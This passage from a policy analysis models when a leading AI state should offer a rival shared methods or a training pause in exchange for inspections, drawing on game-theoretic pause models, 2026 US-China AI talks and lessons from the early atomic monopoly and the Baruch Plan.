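| Offer | All new methods | Use of an older model, then methods older than 15 months | A joint limit on AI-run research, plus safety research |
| Request | The follower's methods, mutual inspections and a speed limit | A halt to the largest training runs, with inspections | The same limit, with inspections |
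| Risk must fall | From 30% to 19% | From 30% to 25% | From 45% to 28% |

The first leader's lead is heading towards 2.4 months anyway. Even if publishing everything erased that lead, the deal would be worthwhile if it cut the risk to 19%. The leader shouldn't ask for a complete halt, because a follower this close would probably rather race. It should keep its weights and chips, which would still give it some advantage if the deal failed.

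The second leader should never publish everything, because keeping its lead is worth 67 and being level with the follower is worth at most 55, even with no risk of catastrophe. It could start by offering monitored use of a model 12 months behind its best, which would still be six months ahead of the follower's. A follower that halts its largest training runs will also want something it can keep, so the leader could release some of its methods older than 15 months after each successful inspection. Its lead would settle at about 12 months.

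The third leader's main concession is giving up the chance to compound its lead. It should withhold research methods and AI research assistants, because these could start the follower's own take-off sooner. The follower has good reason to accept a joint limit, since it would otherwise fall far behind. The leader's choice depends mostly on how dangerous it thinks compounding is. If the risk of a race were 30% instead of 45%, holding on would be worth 69, and the limit would have to cut the risk to about 8.5% to be worthwhile.

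## Deciding when to offer a deal and how long it can last

Suppose one of the leader's training methods will leak in six months. Today the leader can offer the follower six months of early access, but if it waits three months, it can offer only half as much.

The leader keeps finding new methods, though, so it should count every method that hasn't leaked yet. Suppose it finds one method a month and each leaks after six months. In any given month, it holds one method with six months of secrecy left, one with five, and so on down to one, for a total of 21 months of early access.

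| Delay before each method leaks | Total early access the leader can sell |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 21 months |
| 12 months | 78 months |

If the delay stays at six months, the leader will have as much to offer next year as it has today, but if the delay falls to three months, the leader will have less than a third as much. A leader whose secrets are leaking faster should therefore propose a deal soon.

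A leader whose lead is widening should instead wait, since next year it will have more to offer and a better fallback if talks fail. But if the lead will soon start to compound, the leader should make its offer before then. In the test of Stafford and Trager's pact, a leader whose lead had begun to compound did much better by keeping its discoveries, so it would no longer sign. A follower that foresees this may turn to sabotage or a crash programme instead of waiting for an offer. Nobody knows when compounding will start, so it is safer to make the offer early.

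### Build the lead first, or offer early?

Anthropic wants the United States to build a large lead before negotiating. It argues that the country needs such a lead to get good terms from authoritarian states, and that 2026 will probably prove to be America's "breakaway opportunity". It also expects a close race to make governments reluctant to regulate AI, for fear of falling behind. A large lead would reduce that fear even if talks with China failed.

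A leader has reason to offer a deal early, while the outcome is uncertain and both sides still have something to give up. The follower can offer to stop trying to win, and the leader has a selfish reason to keep its word because it might still lose. Once the leader is sure to win, the follower has little to offer and little reason to trust the leader.

Timing is the main weakness of Anthropic's plan. By the earlier estimate, the United States would need more than two years to build even a 12-month lead if it halved diffusion now. Several forecasters expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. Negotiations could therefore begin after the developments they were meant to control.

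An early offer looks better for the United States in December 2026. If the lead is six to eight months at the end of 2027, waiting a year would add at most two months to it. Washington can also keep tightening security and chip controls while it negotiates.

### Gan's agreement game

A deal also has to last. Gan models one in which both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. The capability gap then stays the same, although either country could secretly resume development.

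Gan assumes that each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and that the two expect to split control equally in an open race. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| What happens | Calculation for one country | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
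| It cheats and the other doesn't respond in time | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, but it could gain another 0.7 by cheating successfully. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheating country gets only 1.0. Let p be the chance that they catch it in time. Cheating doesn't pay if

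*p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5*

which requires p to be at least 32%.

Each country pays 27 × m for inspections, where m is the average number of times a month that inspectors would discover a secret programme. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause, so m can be at most about 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window, to have a 32% chance of catching a cheating country. If cheating can succeed in less time, the monitoring needed to deter it costs more than the deal is worth.

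### Why the deal expires

In Gan's example, compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. Both countries' models stay frozen, but a secret programme that starts later has more chips and takes less time to catch up.

| Months into the pause | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | 12.00 | 10.25 | 8.61 | 7.10 | 5.74 |
| Discoveries per month needed to deter it | 0.032 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.067 |
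| Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | 1.64 | 1.49 | 1.30 | 1.04 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. By month 24 the pause is worth 0.70 to each country, less than the 1.0 each would get from a race. The capability gap stays the same over this period, so officials who watched only the gap would miss the change.

Inspections therefore have to uncover secret programmes faster as the pause goes on. Ten months would be fast enough for a programme that began on the first day, but if it began in month 12, the follower would overtake the leader before inspectors found it.

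### What makes it last longer

| Change to Gan's example | Month until which the deal holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Both countries do matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting a paused programme takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
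| The leader expects 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |

Halving the cost of monitoring makes a deal last for most of the proposed 36-month pause. After month 31.8, the leader is due to restart before a cheating follower could catch up. The longer deal is a strong reason to pay for better inspection technology before the talks start.

With matched safety research, the follower agrees to do as much safety work as the leader, and inspectors check that it does. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the risk of catastrophe by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game's 10% risk raises the pause's value from 2.5 to 2.6, which shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. The extra inspections cancel this benefit if they raise monitoring costs by more than 27%. A leader could help the follower keep its promise by sharing its own safety research.

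If compute were frozen as well, a secret programme would need as long to catch up late in the pause as at the start. But both countries would lose the civilian benefits of the extra chips. Plan A, which proposes a five-year pause, would need some combination of these measures to last that long.

The last two rows of the table complicate Anthropic's case. A compute advantage makes a pause easier to police, because a follower with fewer chips needs longer to catch up. But if the pause preserves the shares of control that each side expects from a race, a larger share for the leader means the follower gains less from the pause and is more tempted to cheat. When the leader's expected share is 65%, Gan's formulas allow no deal.

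Gan's game doesn't include sharing, but we can add it. Suppose the leader expects 60% of control and promises the follower services worth 0.2, about a tenth of what the pause is already worth to the follower. Providing them lowers the leader's payoff by the same amount, and the follower receives them only if it has kept to the pause. The deal then holds until about month 13 instead of month 2.9. If the leader provides the services in advance, the deal lasts only until about month 4, because a follower that cheats still keeps their benefit. Methods would be a poor thing to offer, since they would help the follower catch up if it cheated later.

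### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs rather than estimating them from data, so the dates are not forecasts. They also change a lot under other reasonable assumptions.

The game's risks are much milder than those in Gan's own simulation of AI development, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. With the simulation's risks, restarting is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather stay paused even after catching the follower cheating. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the deal then holds until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the countries gain so little from a pause that the deal fails almost immediately.

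The 12-month estimate for catching up may also be too high. If Beijing pooled its chips and needed only eight or nine months to catch up, Gan's results suggest the deal would hold for about four to eight months.

Even a deal that deters cheating isn't very secure. At the 32% threshold, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take inspections about three and a half times as intensive as either country would pay for. A leader that can't accept a 68% chance of failure would need much cheaper monitoring.

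Gan's assumption that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive success may make the deal look too fragile. In the simulation, a leader that restarts on schedule still reaches the final level of AI first, in month 39.6, so overtaking it matters only if the follower can do something important with a temporary lead.

The direction of the effects is more reliable than the dates. More compute makes a pause harder to keep, and cheaper inspections make it easier. An adviser should therefore prefer a short agreement that the two countries can renew after each review, even if they hope it will last for years.

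### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The United States and China are still far from a deal of this kind. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They met again at the White House in September. Just before that summit, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported low expectations of a serious accord, because both countries saw the race as decisive.

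The September summit created the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the channel for AI incidents, but the White House didn't define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the talks but said they must not "drift toward global governance". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

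Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had suggested the alert system to Chinese officials a few days earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that he kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Easing those controls is one of the few American concessions likely to interest Beijing.

On 10 November, Bessent said the US and China would also share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the two countries still hadn't said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

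Trump and Xi agreed on human control of military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reported Bessent's view that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American companies to keep their lead. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But the Commerce Department had tightened chip controls three days before the meeting, and the dispute over them remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

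The alert channel relies on governments to report their own accidents, so it wouldn't reveal a secret programme. The exchange on testing is more promising, because matched safety research would need tests that both sides accept. American policy is currently closer to building the lead first.

After agreeing to talk, the two countries took four months to agree on an alert channel, and that agreement did not define what counts as an incident. A deal with inspections would probably take much longer, so a leading state should start talks well before it needs an agreement.

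### When to reopen the assessment

An adviser should repeat the assessment about every six months. In Gan's example, six months of compute growth cuts the follower's catch-up time by roughly a month and a half. Some events justify a new assessment immediately.

If the share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic rises from 26% to more than half, or if AI progress speeds up without faster growth in compute, the adviser should raise the one-in-three estimate that returns compound. The leader may then soon become unwilling to share, so any offer of a joint limit on AI-run research should go out quickly.

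A follower that has caught up by stealing model weights is unlikely to accept a one-sided halt, so the leader should ask for limits that bind both countries. If the theft happens while a pause is already in force, the follower no longer needs time to catch up. In Gan's model, no amount of monitoring can then deter cheating unless a country needs a lead of many months to gain a decisive advantage.

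**A change in chip rules or deliveries.** Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and that Chinese companies had ordered few. Permission to buy a better chip, or large H200 deliveries, would speed up China's own research. In one variation of Gan's model, the follower relies less on diffusion and its own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed instead of 13%, which takes about four times as much compute. The deal then holds only until month 8.0. Strict enforcement of the new rule on rented chips would have the opposite effect.

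A strong new Chinese model isn't enough by itself to reopen the assessment, since the shorter lag may reflect only the timing of releases.

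## Checking the method against past technological leads

In 1945 the United States had a much longer lead over the Soviet Union in atomic weapons than it has over China in AI today, and US officials disagreed about whether to bargain while the lead lasted. We know how that lead ended, so we can apply the method to it and check the result. We can use later cases to test single steps of the method, such as sharing with a close follower or offering technology that doesn't exist yet.

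### Forecasts of the atomic monopoly

The American government clearly owned its nuclear lead in 1945. It had paid for the research and owned the bombs, so it could use or withhold nearly all of that lead. It was less free to share it, because in a 1943 agreement the United States and Britain had each promised not to tell a third party about the bomb without the other's consent, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*.

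The length of the lead was much harder to judge. In his *Memorandum discussed with the President* (April 1945), Secretary of War Stimson told President Truman that no other country could match the American position for some years, but that the monopoly would almost certainly end. Forecasts of when it would end varied enormously. The table draws on the Department of Energy's history, forecasts Gordin collected in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, and a CIA account of early intelligence estimates.

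| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Time until a Soviet bomb | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, heads of wartime science | September 1944 | 3 or 4 years | 1947–1948 |
| Groves, head of the bomb project | Spring 1945 | 20 years | 1965 |
| Groves | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at peacetime effort | 1952–1955 |
| Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years in complete secrecy | 1960–1965 |
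| Bethe and Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| The CIA's forerunner | October 1946 | 4 to 7 years | 1950–1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. Bush and Conant's forecast was the closest. It was a year or two too early if they were counting from 1944, but almost exactly right if they were counting from the first American bomb.

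### From Stimson's memorandum to the Baruch Plan

In July 1945 Stimson wanted to use the American head start on the atomic bomb to press for political change in the Soviet Union. By September he had concluded that Moscow would resent such a demand too much for it to work. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) instead proposed approaching Moscow directly, with British backing. All three countries would stop making and improving bombs, and the United States would lock away those it had. They might also share commercial uses of atomic energy.

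Stimson expected the monopoly to last between four and 20 years, and argued that its exact length mattered less than whether the Soviet Union would be a willing partner when it ended. He accepted that an early approach might let Moscow build a bomb "a little sooner", but thought the greater danger was increasing Soviet distrust by negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip". His deputy, Patterson, supported the plan and pointed out that it didn't involve revealing how to make the weapon (*Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*). But Stimson's memorandum didn't explain how anyone would check that the others had stopped.

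Truman didn't make the direct approach. According to the Department of Energy, Bush complained that autumn that international policy on the bomb was "in a thoroughly chaotic condition". In December the two countries agreed to set up a United Nations commission, and most of the detailed proposals came the following year. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes them at length.

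| Proposal | What Washington would give up | What Moscow would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Stimson, September 1945 | Making bombs and the free use of existing ones, from the start | Its bomb programme, from the start |
| Acheson-Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Plants and bombs, in stages | Uranium and dangerous research, in stages |
| Baruch Plan, June 1946 | Its bombs, at the end | Information on its resources at the start, and its veto over punishment |
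| Gromyko Plan, June 1946 | All its bombs within three months | The right to build bombs, with penalties left to each country's own laws |

The Acheson-Lilienthal report came from a State Department committee whose advisers included Robert Oppenheimer. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run all dangerous atomic work. The authority would spread its plants across several countries so that no one country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. Spreading the plants was a sensible answer to the fear of betrayal, but it would have protected the Soviet Union only once they were built.

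Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan at the United Nations, added to it "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, which no country could veto. The Department of Energy calls this Baruch's one major change. A veto would have meant little, since other countries could still have gone to war over a broken treaty. The order of the plan's steps was probably worse for Moscow than losing the veto. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to play.

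In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

### What shortened the monopoly

Historians credit espionage with the largest measurable saving of time. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of David Holloway's history of the Soviet project, reports that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, so spies saved them between one and three years. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Von Hippel notes that Soviet designers tested the American design before their own because they feared execution if their first test failed.

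The American government published other information itself. The Smyth Report, an official account of the project, came out within days of the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves supported publication, partly to show the limits of what people could say in public. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The first edition mentioned that an unexpected "poisoning" effect had nearly stopped the American reactors, but a later edition left the sentence out. The Russian translation included it, so someone in Moscow had compared the two editions, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. Zaidi and Dafoe call the report especially helpful to the Soviet project, but nobody has estimated how much time it saved.

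Soviet work mattered at least as much as either kind of leak. Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that two Soviet physicists had calculated by 1941 that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's top priority, and by 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it. A hundred tons of uranium oxide found in Germany saved about a year on the first experimental reactor.

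These savings overlap, so we can't add them up. Gordin finds that shortages of uranium and industrial capacity slowed the Soviet project most. If so, better designs could have saved only limited time, and the lower end of Holloway's range for the time saved by espionage seems more likely.

### What the assessment would have advised

An adviser in September 1945 would have had estimates of four to 20 years for how long the American monopoly would last, and good reason to expect it to end. An atomic bomb doesn't help physicists design the next one, so the lead wouldn't compound. Opening talks in 1945 instead of 1948 would have had little downside if the monopoly lasted 20 years. If it lasted four, talks that opened in 1948 would probably have finished after the Soviet Union had its own bomb. The method therefore supports an early offer, which Stimson also favoured.

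Keeping the nuclear monopoly was also worth less than it seemed. The United States had nine bombs in 1946 and 13 in 1947, too few to threaten a country as large as the Soviet Union, and Fuchs had told Moscow how few there were. Washington never worked out how to use them to win concessions. Soviet negotiators took a harder line to show that the bomb didn't frighten them.

Hindsight supports the timing of the request but casts doubt on its size. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, first promised a bomb by 1947. Stalin would therefore have thought he was giving up a weapon he could have within about two years, while Groves thought the Soviets were a decade or two from building one. In Stafford and Trager's model, a follower that close refuses to stop. So the adviser should have asked how far behind Stalin thought he was, but the United States had no agents in the Soviet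 Union who could answer that.

The method would also have missed part of Stalin's objection to inspection. Several American generals and writers were calling for an attack before the Soviet Union could finish its bomb, and inspections would have revealed the locations of the targets. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine inspections thorough enough for Washington that Moscow would not have seen as a threat to its survival.

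### Could an offer have succeeded?

Most of the evidence suggests that Stalin would have refused to give up the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of international control "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet plan, said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would have built a bomb anyway, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Holloway began his history sympathetic to the physicist Niels Bohr's call for early openness with Moscow, but no longer held that view when he finished.

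Other historians put more of the blame on Washington. Martin Sherwin argued in *A World Destroyed* (1975) that Roosevelt had chosen an Anglo-American monopoly over Bohr's approach during the war. Holloway's own evidence partly supports this criticism. Apart from arranging the UN commission, the American and Soviet governments didn't discuss the bomb between Hiroshima and June 1946. Holloway thinks that telling Stalin plainly about the bomb at Potsdam might have done some good, though Stalin could also have taken it as a threat.

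The sceptics are probably right about disarmament, but their evidence is much less relevant to smaller agreements, such as limits on testing or regular private talks, which nobody seriously tried. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws a similar lesson for AI, that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly over a dangerous technology.

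### Sharing with Britain after it had caught up

Britain lost access to American atomic research even though it was an ally. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war unless both countries ended it (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). Roosevelt showed the agreement to none of his advisers. After he died, American officials had no authenticated text, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy, according to an editor's note on the agreement.

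In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing atomic weapon information with any foreign country. Britain decided to build its own bomb and tested it in October 1952, just over seven years after the first American test. The two governments discussed restoring cooperation in 1949, but the talks ended early the next year, when the arrest of Klaus Fuchs for leaking atomic secrets made the United States unwilling to share them even with an ally.

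Congress changed the law in 1958 to let the government share weapon designs, but only with allies that had already made "substantial progress" of their own. Britain had successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, though the test wasn't the only cause of the change. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October, and later that month President Eisenhower had promised the British that he would ask Congress to change the law.

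American secrets were worth far less to Britain in 1958 than in 1946, under the rule that a follower gains only the time until it would get a method anyway. The United States therefore gave up little by sharing them, and the ban had mostly made an ally repeat American work. A leader can't expect the same result with a rival, which might use what it learned against the leader. But the case shows why a follower should be wary of a promise that only one president has made.

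### Civilian technology for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, comes closest to a successful bargain of this kind. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. *The IAEA Solution* counts about 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons and only nine that have. It credits civilian aid with helping to persuade Egypt and Ukraine, but accepts that American protection of allies and other factors also kept the number down.

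Researchers disagree about whether civilian nuclear aid reduced weapons programmes. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* (2012) found that countries receiving it were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they faced military threats. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) instead attributed the danger to sensitive help, such as plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) argued that a civilian programme makes a secret weapons programme technically easier, but also easier to detect and to punish with sanctions.

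These findings are hard to compare because countries that want a bomb may also seek civilian aid as cover. Civilian aid can also help a country build a bomb. In the 1950s, before the treaty existed, Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful use, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test. On balance, the evidence supports sharing finished services, such as electricity or reactor fuel, more than the means of making bomb material. This is another reason for a leader to withhold AI research assistants.

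In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for reactor fuel, money and assurances about its borders. Russia, one of the countries that gave those assurances, seized Crimea 20 years later. A follower that knows this history will want to keep some way of restarting its programme.

### Reagan's offer of a technology he didn't have

In 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles, and soon afterwards suggested that the United States might share them with the Soviet Union. He repeated the offer to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at their Reykjavik summit in October 1986. Gorbachev didn't take it seriously, pointing out that the United States wouldn't even share oil equipment or dairy machinery.

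The summit failed mainly because Gorbachev wanted to confine the research to laboratories for ten years and Reagan refused. The defences Reagan imagined never appeared, so the Soviet Union would have made real concessions for nothing. Even if the defences had worked, Moscow would have been vulnerable between the day the United States switched them on and the day it shared them. In 1987 the two countries signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles, after Gorbachev stopped insisting that the deal also limit missile defence.

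An American promise to share the benefits of future superintelligence would meet the same objection, particularly while the United States restricts chip sales. A small transfer of something that already works would be more persuasive.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Private ownership makes the American AI lead harder to trade than the atomic one. Truman could have stopped bomb production by order, but a president today has no clear power to halt private AI development. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that AI already has great economic value worldwide, so banning it would cost far more than banning atomic weapons would have in 1946.

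Copying is also much faster with AI. Even with Fuchs's information, the Soviet Union needed years of mining and construction, whereas a state that stole model weights could use them immediately if it had enough chips. Uranium turned out to be fairly common once countries looked for it, but advanced chips depend on machines that very few companies can build, so controls on chips may last longer than Groves's control of uranium did.

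We can't learn anything about a lead that compounds from the atomic case. The danger of waiting in 1948 was that the American lead would disappear, whereas a leader in AI that waits might get too far ahead to want a deal.

Also, no single test would prove that a rival had caught up in AI. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test within days, and Truman announced the test less than a month later. A developer could start using AI to run most of its research without producing any comparable signal. Inspectors would have to infer the change from the developer's chips, electricity use and staff, and governments might argue for months about what the evidence meant.

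### Errors an adviser should look for

1. **Overestimating how long a secret lasts.** In June 1948 Groves wrote that the Soviet Union couldn't build a bomb in less than a decade even if it had received complete American blueprints in 1945, according to War on the Rocks. It tested one 14 months later. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog finds that almost every wartime discussion of postwar secrecy had concluded that it wouldn't work.
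2. **Trusting the people with the most secrets.** Gordin finds that they tended to give the longest forecasts. Groves knew that his side controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, but not how much was still undiscovered.
3. **Letting the date slide.** Experts said "five years" in 1945 and were still saying it in 1948, when the CIA's most likely date was mid-1953. Forecasters should name a date and explain any change to it.
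4. **Leaving the milestone vague.** A forecast might have meant a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. "Matching American AI" is at least as vague.
5. **Assuming normal effort.** Groves judged what a ruined economy could do in peacetime. Stalin was willing to starve the rest of the economy to get the bomb.
6. **Counting only known leaks.** Groves knew about some Soviet spying but seems to have left it out of his forecasts. Other leaks can stay hidden for decades. Historians identified a fourth Soviet spy in the bomb project only in 2019, as The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* reported.
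7. **Ignoring the forecaster's interests.** The US Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, expected a Soviet one soon, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, expected a longer wait. AI developers and chipmakers have similar reasons to prefer one estimate of the Chinese lag over another.
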